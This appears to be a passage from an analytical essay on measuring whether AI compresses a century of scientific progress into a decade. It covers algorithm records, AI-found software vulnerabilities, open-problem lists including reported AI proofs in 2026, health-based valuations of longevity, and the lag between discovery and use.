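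By August 2026 none of the seven had clearly changed slope. AI had contributed a little to some of them. Five nanoGPT improvements are credited partly to AI, and together they account for a fairly small share of the total. Stockfish's developers have credited a language model with one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. The exponent for matrix multiplication fell from 2.81 to 2.38 between 1969 and 1990 and has barely moved since. People found all of these improvements to the exponent, although AI has found better methods for matrices of particular sizes.

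The nanoGPT record also shows how much the starting date matters. It hardly improved from January to August 2025 but has improved regularly since September. Progress has sped up sharply compared with the lull, but it is unclear whether it has sped up over the whole period. A 700-fold gain in seven years is already about 2.5-fold a year, so doubling that pace would mean improving about 6.5-fold every year.

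Public records probably miss some of what is happening. AI companies have reported using their own models to make their software more efficient, and they have commercial reasons to keep the best methods secret. At least one has also limited how far its public models will help with building frontier AI. So the lack of a break is better evidence about open competitions than about research inside the companies.

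### Flaws in software

The discovery of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, looks very different. The last column of the table shows each partial year as a full-year pace.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 | Credited to AI in 2026 | Pace relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 | 8 times |
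| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18, and perhaps 9 more | 11 times |
| Firefox, a web browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 | 2.5 times |

The US National Vulnerability Database, which covers software of all kinds, had recorded as many vulnerabilities by early August as in all of 2025. For cURL and OpenSSL, the rise is close to the tenfold speed-up that a compressed century needs, and much of it comes from vulnerabilities credited to AI. For Firefox and Microsoft, AI-credited vulnerabilities account for only a small part of the rise, perhaps because finders don't always disclose their methods.

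Many of the new flaws are minor. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were low-severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The number of more serious flaws has generally risen less. The security firm VulnCheck found that the number of flaws attackers are known to use rose 10% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, while reported flaws rose 45%. Attackers may take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the gap could still narrow.

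It is also unclear how long the surge can last. Old programs contain a limited number of flaws, and AI may be working through a backlog that human reviewers never had time for. Companies have also spent heavily on the search, with Anthropic alone promising up to $100 million in free use of a model for finding and fixing flaws. If similar spending on algorithms would have produced a similar rise, the difference between the two fields reflects where people chose to use AI more than what AI can do. Flaws could equally be easier for AI to find, or better recorded. AI agents compiled these series from public sources, and although people audited the results, some mistakes probably remain.

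### Lists of open problems

Mathematics has few performance curves, but mathematicians have published lists of unsolved problems since at least 1900, when David Hilbert's list of 23 appeared. They choose the problems before anyone knows who will solve them, so the lists avoid the hindsight that affects lists of past discoveries.

The wording of a fixed list may still leave room for argument. Hilbert's list can be split into 28 separate questions. As of August 2026, 12 had solutions that could be dated, the latest to 1998. Seven were open, and nine could not be classified because they were vague, disputed or only partly solved.

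A list of open problems can also run out. Ben Green's list of 100 open problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics, has circulated since 2018. Mathematicians solved 13 from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. At ten times that pace they would finish the rest in less than five years, so the list could not support a ten-year test. Solvers also tend to take the easier problems first, so progress through a list can slow even if they are as capable as before. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, had 13 solutions by 2010 but only four more by August 2026.

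One remedy is to divide the number of problems solved each year by the number still open, but this requires knowing when each problem joined the list, and the Open Problems Project lacks some of those dates. Editors could also replace solved problems with new ones of similar difficulty, but choosing them requires some of the judgement that a fixed list avoids.

Short lists of problems measure progress very coarsely. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and until September 2026 mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. At that rate, each further solution counts as 26 years of progress. The rate is also very uncertain, because one solution in 26 years is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one every five years.

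Long lists have the opposite weakness, because they mix deep problems with minor ones. The Erdős problems are one such list. The website that tracks them shows an unexplained rise in solutions in 2024 and another rise in 2026, when AI solved many. These dates are the years of the papers the site cites. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, warns against using its records to judge how quickly people solve problems, because a solution may be decades old before the editors hear of it.

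In April 2026 Bloom published a list of the ten Erdős problems that seemed most important. It included the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture during a test on a collection of Erdős problems. Because Bloom's list came first, the result couldn't have influenced the judgement that the problem mattered.

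As of August 2026, the evidence that mathematics had sped up was suggestive but weak. Solvers had settled two of Green's problems and half of a third since the end of 2025. AI was responsible for one of the two and for the half. Even if the half counts as a full solution, at the old rate there would be a roughly 13% chance of three or more solutions in eight months. AI had also helped solve one of the 18 problems that Stephen Smale listed in 1998, by finding a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions.

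### Solutions in the autumn of 2026

On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the six Millennium Prize Problems still unsolved (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). The question is whether a smooth fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents working together proved that it can, 88 hours after the first agents started. A different model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

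On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

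| List | Solved by August 2026 | Solved with AI since |
|---|---|---|
| Hilbert, 1900 | 12 of 28 questions | Riemann hypothesis |
| Smale, 1998 | 5 of 18 problems | Riemann hypothesis; Navier–Stokes, if judges accept the version with an outside force |
| Clay, 2000 | 1 of 7 problems | Riemann hypothesis, Navier–Stokes |

If the old Clay rate was one solution in 26 years, the chance of two or more in a single year would be 1 in 1,400. Even at the highest rate compatible with the record, it would be about 2%. This is strong evidence that famous problems are being solved faster, but adding the three lists together would exaggerate the speedup because the Riemann hypothesis is on all of them.

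The Navier–Stokes result also shows how much a list's wording affects what counts as solved. OpenAI's agents considered a fluid acted on by a smooth outside force. Clay's official statement allows such a force, so the problem counts as solved, but mathematicians kept working on it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof. Their result adds nothing to the count on a list that already marks the problem as solved.

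Partial progress before a solution doesn't count on these lists either. In August, Anthropic asked Claude to try to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and the model failed but found a new related result. On all three lists, mathematicians' progress on the hypothesis went from zero to complete in one day in November.

Other AI results from the autumn were on none of the three lists. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) describes an OpenAI proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the AI proof of 18 October covers every dimension. It also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, because both follow from local smoothing, so it could be counted as one solution or three.

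OpenAI's system also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. Hundreds of papers had relied on it to argue that other problems were hard. A list of open problems would count the disproof as one more problem solved, but would not subtract the conclusions that lost their support. A third result concerns another Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory. Unlike the other two, it had no machine-checked proof in late October, and physicists were still reviewing it.

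In December, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace (other than zero) into itself. Such a space is roughly ordinary geometry extended to infinitely many dimensions. Claude built an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reran the proof through three checkers and confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces. This confirmation mattered because mathematicians already had counterexamples for the broader class of Banach spaces.

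Local smoothing and the invariant subspace problem were famous long before AI solved them, but anyone who adds them to a yardstick now is choosing from problems already known to be solved. Failures are also hard to count. In September, OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems, then moved agents from the others to Navier–Stokes once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so the others never got an equal attempt.

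The value of these solutions also depends on which account of progress is used. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge released only the code, about 17 million lines. The proof adds little to understanding until mathematicians extract its ideas. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* similarly describes the October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

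A backlog may also explain part of the burst. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least ten years. After the announcement, other companies' and OpenAI's own public models managed at least one of the same proofs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, takes this as a sign of an "overhang" of results that existing models could already prove if someone asked. If so, solutions would come quickly while AI worked through the old problems and slow down afterwards. Problems posed from now on are a cleaner test because they have had no time to form a backlog. Editors could record the date and expected difficulty of each new problem and compare how long it stays open with how long similar problems lasted before AI.

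## Valuing progress by gains in health and welfare

Economists can also measure progress by what people gain from it, which suits Amodei's predictions about disease and lifespan. They estimate how much longer people live than before and multiply the extra years by what a year of life is worth. By this measure, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count only if it eventually improved people's lives, however much it mattered to mathematicians.

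### Putting a price on an extra year

Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, set out a widely used version of this method. In yearly steps, the value of a medical advance to a person aged *a* is

value = sum, from *t* = *a* onwards, of *v*_*t* × Δ*S*_*t* / (1 + *r*)^(*t* − *a*)

Here Δ*S*_*t* is the increase in the person's chance of being alive at age *t*, *v*_*t* is the value of a year of life at that age, and *r* is the interest rate, which makes distant years count for less. Adding up the results for everyone alive and for future generations gives the value to society.

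Suppose a treatment saves three in every hundred 50-year-old men from dying at 60, but something else kills those three at 65. Each man's chance of being alive is 3 percentage points higher between ages 60 and 65. If a year of life is worth $300,000 and the interest rate is 3.5%, the treatment is worth about $30,000 to each man. If doctors could also keep the three alive until 75, the same treatment would be worth $76,000.

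The example shows why curing one disease may add little to life expectancy, since the people it saves may soon die of another. It also shows why progress against several diseases at once is worth more than the combined value of progress against each one alone. Murphy and Topel estimate that the fall in American death rates between 1970 and 2000 made further progress 18% more valuable.

Economists estimate the dollar value of a year of life from the extra pay people want for taking risks. If workers want $500 more a year to take a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them receive $5 million for one expected death. Murphy and Topel use the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure of $6.3 million per expected death and spread it over the years a person has left. Their value for a single year peaks at over $350,000 around age 50 and falls by more than half by age 80. This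 value is far more than most people earn in a year because it includes free time and the enjoyment people get from things beyond what they pay for them.

These prices are uncertain. For a 50-year-old man earning $60,000, Murphy and Topel's formula gives a price between $169,000 and $731,000, depending on how willing people are to shift spending between years and how poor they would have to be before life stopped being worth living. Other economists have used as little as $25,000. This uncertainty matters less for a compression claim, because doubling the price of every year doubles the gains of both the AI decade and the baseline. But price differences between ages do matter, because on Murphy and Topel's prices, a treatment that helps 80-year-olds counts for less than half as much per year gained as one that helps 50-year-olds.

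### The 20th century in dollars

American life expectancy rose by about 30 years in the 20th century. Murphy and Topel value this gain at roughly $1.3 million for the average American alive in 2000. They estimate that a 30-year-old man would be nearly indifferent to an offer of $1 million to accept the life expectancy of 1900, which was 11.3 years shorter at that age. They also cite a 2003 study in which Nordhaus compared giving up the health gains since 1950 with giving up the rise in living standards, and found the two worth about the same.

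They also value each decade's gains using that decade's incomes, so the gains can be compared directly with GDP. The figures are yearly averages per person in 2004 dollars.

| Decade | GDP | Value of longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1910 | $6,011 | $4,987 |
| 1940–1950 | $13,592 | $12,314 |
| 1960–1970 | $20,343 | $2,381 |
| 1970–1980 | $25,342 | $12,839 |
| 1990–2000 | $32,057 | $8,240 |

Health and the economy did not advance together. In the 1960s GDP grew strongly, but health improved less than in any other decade of the century. In the 1970s economic growth was slow and death rates fell quickly. The health gains over all ten decades were worth about $670,000 per person. Repeating them in a single decade would require gains worth $67,000 per person each year, eight times the pace of the 1990s and 28 times the pace of the 1960s.

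That total is only about half of the $1.3 million, partly because Americans in 2000 were richer than their grandparents and would pay more for the same extra year. Murphy and Topel's model implies that the value of a year of life rises by at least about 1.33% for each 1% rise in income. If AI doubled incomes, the same improvement in survival would look at least 2.5 times as valuable even if medicine had advanced no faster, so a fair test has to fix the dollar value of a year beforehand.

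### Slower ageing and wider measures of welfare

*All's well that ages well* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) estimates that treatments to slow ageing itself would be worth $38 trillion if they added one year to American life expectancy, and $367 trillion if they added ten. Ten years are worth nearly ten times as much as one because slower ageing also keeps people healthy for longer. In an earlier draft, Ellison and colleagues explain that improvements in health bring diminishing gains unless people also live longer.

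By comparison, Murphy and Topel value the fall in death rates from 1970 to 2000 at $95 trillion, or about $15 trillion per year of life expectancy gained. Their figure is for a smaller and poorer population and leaves out the value of better health, but the gap between it and the $38 trillion estimate is still a reason for caution. Medical Xpress' *Targeting aging could reap huge financial rewards* (2021) warns that the $38 trillion is highly sensitive to the model's inputs. A later study by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, covers a range of countries and values one more year of life expectancy at about 4% to 5% of GDP annually.

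In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) combine consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality into one measure of a country's welfare. This measure is a consumption equivalent, the level of consumption that would make life in a reference country as attractive as life in the country being measured. They find that, across countries, mortality accounts for more of the difference between this measure and GDP than any other component.

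A simplified version shows how heavily such a measure can weight health. Suppose that well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, and that a year of life is worth five times what a person consumes in a year. Living 10% longer then has the same value as multiplying consumption by e^(0.1 × 5), or 1.65. If consumption grew in line with productivity, at 1.25% a year, that increase would take 40 years. So raising the average lifespan from 80 to 88 years would count as 40 years of economic progress, or 20 if a year of life were worth half as much.

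Jones and Klenow (2016) note in an appendix that the index assumes fixed death rates at each age and a common growth rate for consumption. Someone using it in the middle of a decade of rapid AI-driven change would therefore miss improvements still to come.

### How much of the gain came from research

More than half of the century's gain for newborns had come by 1930, over a decade before penicillin was widely available. The physician Thomas McKeown attributed the fall in mortality to economic and social change and gave little credit to medicine or public health. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) report in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* that later evidence overturned his thesis, but that researchers still debate how much health depends on broad social conditions and how much on targeted measures.

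Science also contributed to better sanitation. Cities cleaned up their water partly because germ theory, which Amodei counts as a major discovery, explained how dirty water spread disease. Changes in behaviour are just as hard to classify. Research showed that smoking kills, and many people gave it up. Murphy and Topel argue that about half the value of the resulting health gain should be subtracted, because smokers lost something they enjoyed.

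American life expectancy at birth rose by about seven years between 1960 and 2000. In 2006, David Cutler, Allison Rosen and Sandeep Vijan credited half of that gain to medical care, which put the cost of each year gained at $19,900. They based the one-half share on earlier studies and did not measure it themselves, so it is an assumption. It also covers all medical care, including treatments that were already old in 1960, so the share due to new research could be smaller.

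The assumption makes a large difference. Murphy and Topel subtract $35 trillion of extra medical spending from their $95 trillion of gains since 1970, leaving about $61 trillion. If medical care produced only half of the gains, the net benefit of that spending falls to $13 trillion and is negative for the 1980s. These figures leave out improvements in the quality of life, which Murphy and Topel think could be worth more than the extra years. But they assume that a 55-year-old with the same death rate as a 49-year-old in an earlier year also has the same quality of life.

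Health can also improve quickly without any new knowledge. Bonnet and colleagues followed 450 regions of western Europe from 1992 to 2019. In the 1990s, men's life expectancy rose by 129 days a year in the regions where it was lowest, compared with 90 days in those where it was highest. The lowest regions gained faster partly because existing treatments for heart disease spread rapidly in eastern Germany after the Berlin Wall fell. The places where people already live longest are therefore a better starting point for finding the effect of new discoveries, since they have less catching up to do.

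### What lifespan would a compressed century bring?

Amodei predicts that a compressed century would double the human lifespan to 150. He calls this "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century. But that trend can be extended in several ways. The demographer James Vaupel, quoted in *In Methuselah's Mould* (2004), expected life expectancy to keep rising by 2.5 years per decade, as it had since 1840. Bonnet and colleagues' figures for the leading tenth of regions in the 2010s, averaged over men and women, show a slower rise.

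| What the next century repeats | Years gained | Life expectancy, starting from 75 | Yearly gain if it takes a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full doubling, as Amodei predicts | 75 | 150 | 7.5 |
| The 20th century's ratio, 75/40 | 66 | 141 | 6.6 |
| The 20th century's gain | 35 | 110 | 3.5 |
| Vaupel's trend | 25 | 100 | 2.5 |
| The pace of Europe's leading regions in the 2010s | 17 | 92 | 1.7 |

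All five gains represent a century of progress under some reading of the record, and the largest is more than four times the smallest. Repeating the ratio is hard to justify because much of the 20th-century rise came from saving infants and children. Saving a child can add many decades to a single life, but that gain can be made only once. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing is a different task, but relies on the idea that smooth trends often continue even when their causes change.

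Gains in life expectancy have slowed recently. In 2024, Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined the eight countries with the highest life expectancy and concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century. According to ZME Science, they defined radical extension as a rise in life expectancy of at least 0.3 years per year and found that no country had kept up that pace. A life expectancy near 110 would require more than 70% of women to reach 100. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that if radical extension had happened, about one in five Japanese women would live past 120 and 6% would reach 150.

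In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) also find a slowdown by following people born in the same year. Across 23 rich countries, the highest life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born from 1939 to 2000, six forecasting methods give gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years. In Switzerland, more than half of the slowdown comes from deaths before age five, which are now so rare that there is little left to gain. Those deaths are already on record, so better medicine for adults can't reverse that part of the slowdown. Gains would stay below the old pace even if adult death rates fell twice as fast as forecast.

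Bonnet and colleagues are more hopeful. They find that progress has slowed mostly in regions that were already behind, and that gains in the leading regions have been "remarkably stable". That description is generous, because women's gains in the leading regions fell from 60 days a year in the 1990s to 44 in the 2010s. The leading regions also change over time. Western inner London rose from 132nd to first place for men between 2005 and 2019, which may have been due as much to who moved there as to better medicine. The historical argument in their reply is more persuasive. In the 1960s many experts thought that mortality had little further to fall, but progress against heart disease soon lowered it much more than they expected.

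The biologist William Mair says in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) that researchers can already slow ageing in other organisms. Amodei cites drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. Neither example shows that such treatments would work in people, but past human death rates can't rule it out, because they come from a time when no treatment that slows human ageing was in use.

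The slowdown makes the compression claim easier to fulfil, because AI has to match only what human biologists would achieve without it. If the next century without AI would add only 17 years to life expectancy, then adding 17 years in a decade would fulfil the claim but fall far short of doubling lifespan, so the two predictions should be scored separately.

Nobody could confirm a life expectancy of 141 within ten years. Statisticians calculate life expectancy from current death rates at each age, and no one is known to have lived past 122, so there would be no death rates for the ages that matter most. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that lifespan might double before anyone knows it. He suggests that reliable biological markers of ageing would let researchers test treatments faster, but they could use a marker in place of survival data only if it predicted survival.

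### Knowledge that has not yet saved anyone

Health measures have a great advantage over counts of papers or patents because a longer and healthier life is valuable in itself. But the benefits can arrive decades after the science. Murphy and Topel's example is better care for newborns that prevents heart attacks 50 years later. Like productivity figures, health measures also miss discoveries that nobody has yet put to use.

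Average life expectancy also depends on who gets treatment and on events unrelated to research. Bonnet and colleagues note that a major innovation often widens the gap between groups at first, because some are better placed to benefit. In the United States, drug deaths and a failure to reduce deaths from heart disease held back life expectancy in the 2010s, even while biologists were developing CRISPR. In Murphy and Topel's accounts, the influenza pandemic after 1917 roughly halved the value of that decade's health gains. A pandemic during an AI decade could also hide medical progress, so anyone using life expectancy as a test should decide beforehand how to count such deaths.

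## Separating discovery from use

Deployment lag is the time between a discovery and its use in products or practice. Because health gains and many technologies can come long after the research behind them, it may make sense to keep separate counts of what people have discovered and what they have put to use. The case for this depends on how long the lags are and how much they vary.

### When the clock starts and stops

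Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, asked research executives at 76 large American manufacturers which of their new products would have been impossible to develop, or delayed by at least a year, without recent academic research. About 11% of the products the firms launched from 1975 to 1985 were in this group. These products, and new processes that depended on academic research in the same way, were introduced an average of about seven years after the research.

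That figure depends on two choices. Mansfield measured each lag from the last finding the product needed, so a 1985 product that relied on findings from 1972 and 1978 had a lag of seven years, not 13. Mansfield also left out research that was more than 15 years old when the product launched. Suppose lags really averaged 20 years and an unused discovery had the same chance of coming into use every year (an exponential distribution). The lags of 15 years or less would then average only 6.6 years. An earlier study by Gellman had no such limit and still found a lag of 7.2 years, but it covered only inventions conceived at universities.

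In *Fundamental stocks of knowledge and productivity growth*, Adams (1990) treated accumulated science as an input to production, like labour or equipment, and estimated that it takes roughly 20 years to affect an industry's productivity. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) followed citations between papers and patents. A paper that a patent cites directly is one step from the patent, a paper cited in that paper is two steps away, and so on. They found that 80% of papers with at least one citation connect to a later patent, according to Kellogg Insight's *connection between science and patents*. Jones roughly estimates that discoveries take a couple of decades to produce practical benefits. As with other patent citations, a chain of citations doesn't prove that the inventor needed the original paper.

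Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) studied 32 medical treatments, each claimed to be effective in a paper with more than 1,000 citations. Science-Based Medicine's *the life cycle of translational research* quotes their main result, a median lag of 24 years between the first description of a treatment and the first such paper. The middle half of the lags ran from 14 to 44 years. MIT Technology Review's *Hard Road for Medical Treatments* (2008) reports that 13 of the 32 treatments later proved ineffective or less effective than first claimed. These 13 had a median lag of 44 years, compared with 17 for the others, because many were old substances, such as vitamin E, for which researchers made large claims only in the 1990s.

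Other studies track discoveries and inventions only until they are adopted. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with newer technologies spreading faster. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, followed seven medical and public health measures until Britain introduced them nationally. Adams and Clemmons (2013), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, studied a shorter interval, measuring only how long scientists take to cite one another.

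| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and Clemmons | A paper appears | Another paper cites it | 6 on average |
| Mansfield | Last academic finding needed | First commercial use | 7 on average |
| Adams | Academic research appears | Industrial productivity rises | About 20 |
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | First description or patent | First highly cited claim that it works | Median 24 |
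| Hanney and colleagues | Researchers choose a measure to test | National introduction in Britain | 18 to 54 |
| Comin and Hobijn | Invention | Adoption in a country | 45 on average |

Averaging these figures would make no sense because they cover different, partly overlapping intervals. Health researchers have nevertheless settled on 17 years as the usual time from research to practice. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Slote Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) found three sources for that number among the 23 studies they reviewed. One added up the average lengths of separate stages, taken from different studies. Another traced four generations of citations in newborn care. The third gave a range of 10 to 17 years, which covered only the time from a drug's discovery to its sale.

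Nearly all these figures also leave out discoveries that nobody ever uses. Of 101 very promising medical claims published in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, only five had led to a licensed treatment by 2003, and only one treatment was widely used. Only about a quarter of the claims had reached a clinical trial after 20 years, according to *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*.

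### What a decade of discoveries would leave in use

If discoveries arrive evenly over *T* years and their delays are exponential with a mean of *m* years, the share in use at the end is

1 − (*m*/*T*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/*m*))

The table applies this to a decade in which discovery runs at ten times its old, steady pace. The last column shows how much comes into use during the decade, including discoveries made before it began. Its unit is the amount that came into use in a normal year before AI.

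| Delay from discovery to use | Share of the decade's discoveries in use at its end | Years' worth of new uses during the decade |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean of 5 years | 57% | 61 |
| Exponential, mean of 17 years | 24% | 32 |
| Exponential, mean of 20 years | 21% | 29 |
| Exactly 17 years every time | 0% | 10 |

If a decade produced a century's worth of discoveries, and the delay between discovery and use averaged 20 years, the decade would see 29 years' worth of new uses. Someone judging the decade by use would see progress at about three times the normal pace and might wrongly reject the claim that it had produced a century's worth of discoveries. Half of the decade's discoveries would be in use about nine years after the decade ended, and 90% about 41 years after.

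The spread of delays matters as much as the average. If every delay were 17 years, everything that came into use during the decade would have been discovered before it began, so a count of uses would show no acceleration. If delays were exponential with the same average, the count would show a threefold acceleration. Medicine probably lies in between. Only a quarter of the lags that Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues measured were shorter than 14 years, whereas a quarter of exponential lags with the same median would be shorter than 10. The exponential rows also assume that every discovery is eventually used. If half were never used, the 21% would fall to about 11%.

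### One count or two

The best argument for two counts is that very different decades can produce the same number of new uses. Suppose AI left the pace of discovery unchanged but cut the average delay before use from 20 years to one, for old discoveries as well as new ones. The backlog of unused discoveries would clear, and the decade would again bring 29 years' worth of new uses, as many as the decade with ten times the normal amount of discovery. But the faster pace of new uses would end once the backlog had cleared, because there would be no extra discoveries to sustain it.

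Doctors may also use a treatment without knowing whether it works. Slote Morris and colleagues mention that doctors routinely gave lidocaine to heart attack patients as a preventive drug for 25 years without evidence that it worked. If we measured progress by counting treatments in use, lidocaine would have counted as progress for all 25 years.

The main objection to separating discovery from use is that a drug trial belongs to both. About 90% of the drugs that enter clinical trials fail, so a promising molecule is not yet a known treatment. It makes sense to draw the line at the end of the trial, counting a proven treatment as a discovery and its later adoption as use. But this slows the discovery count too, because the drug candidates that Altman expects AI to find within weeks wouldn't count until their trials succeeded, although the biology behind them could count earlier.

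Research also continues after use begins. Hanney and colleagues found that laboratory work on the antipsychotic olanzapine went on after several studies in people, so they charted research and adoption as overlapping tracks instead of a single line. Another objection is that the claim's defenders could choose whichever of the two counts favored them, citing discoveries if few patients had benefited, or benefits to patients if discoveries were scarce. Anyone making the prediction should therefore say beforehand which count it refers to.

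These objections are reasons to define the counts carefully, but the counts should stay separate. The simplest record would give each discovery three dates: when researchers established it, when it was first used and when its use became widespread. The last two can be far apart. Bell Labs began developing Unix in 1969, and companies were selling versions of it about 15 years later. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that Microsoft did not adopt Linux, a free version begun in 1991, until 2012.

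Records of this kind can still mislead if someone averages only the completed delays. In the example with a mean delay of 20 years, the discoveries already in use at the end of the decade would have taken about three years on average, because the slower ones would not be in use yet. AI would appear to have cut the delay by 85% even though it had not changed it. A fair comparison would use the share of discoveries in use within, say, five years of being made, both for discoveries made with AI and for those from before it.

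### Which delays AI could shorten

Hanney and colleagues divided their cases into stages, so we can ask where faster research would help. The table shows four of the cases. Amlodipine is a drug for heart disease and high blood pressure, and an aneurysm is a dangerous swelling of an artery.

| Years spent between stages | Amlodipine | Olanzapine | Aneurysm screening | Talking therapy for depression |
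|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery to first study in people | 3 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| First study in people to first large trial | 3 | 7 | 6 | Not applicable |
| First large trial to first review of the evidence | 10 | 5 | 14 | 12, from first study in people |
| Review to national policy | 7 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Policy to introduction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 23 | 20 | 26 | 49 |

Even if AI had cut the times in the first two rows to zero, amlodipine would still have taken 17 years and screening 20. But the drugs' totals overstate how long patients waited, because doctors can prescribe a licensed drug before any national policy recommends it. Britain's main guideline body had only recently begun publishing guidelines when it recommended olanzapine in 2002.

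Some of the early work takes physical time that better reasoning alone cannot eliminate. McCarty notes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week, and that human cells divide only about once a day. Researchers could save time with other methods, such as replacing the usual laboratory bacterium, which doubles every 20 minutes, with one that doubles in under ten. AI might help them find such methods, but somebody would still have to run the experiments.

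Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A cancer drug that extends life by a few months needs a huge study to separate its effect from chance, and regulators must then weigh a small benefit against serious side effects. Drugs that work very well get through trials and approval faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. Amodei sees no obstacle to transforming medicine in five to ten years if each trial takes about a year and each treatment needs a few attempts. If every treatment took three years to go from discovery to use, 70% of a decade's discoveries would be in use by the end of the decade.

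The statistics support part of this argument. Suppose 3% of patients on standard treatment break a bone each year. A one-year trial would need about 11,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, a drug that prevents a fifth of those fractures. It would need about 350 in each group if the drug prevented nine tenths of them. But the smaller trial would have a 70% chance of missing a side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand, and it would be too short to show whether the benefit lasted five years.

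In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo responds to a more recent interview in which Amodei again suggested that trials might take one year. Teslo objects that a higher chance of success doesn't necessarily make a trial faster. The main example is osteoporosis drugs, whose effects are predicted unusually well by tests in rats. About 84% of their final-stage trials succeed as a result, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet these trials still enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough fractures. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

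This shows that better predictions alone do not make trials short. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's point about very effective drugs, because a trial can succeed while showing only a moderate benefit over existing treatment. The Covid vaccines are also an unusual case, because infections were so common that the trials could collect cases quickly. A trial of a treatment for ageing might have to follow people for decades to show that they lived longer. The nine months also leave out the earlier development of mRNA technology, which Amodei says lacked scientific support for years.

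Trials can be shorter if regulators accept an early sign of benefit, such as denser bones, in place of the outcome that patients care about. AI could help find such signs, but getting them accepted is partly an institutional problem. Teslo reports that the effort to get bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, largely because the data were split among companies, few funders wanted to pay for work that would benefit everyone, and the approval process was long and unclear. Regulators can also change the rules for starting a trial. In Australia, sponsors of most early trials need approval from an ethics committee but only have to notify the national regulator. People in the industry told Teslo that trial sites there can start treating patients in about half the time it takes in the United States.

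Trial length also affects which treatments companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found blood cancers, where regulators usually accept early signs of benefit, attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumours. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%. If AI speeds up discovery everywhere but trials remain slow for chronic diseases, new treatments will probably concentrate where results come quickly. The average delay among treatments in use could then fall even if trials got no faster for any disease.

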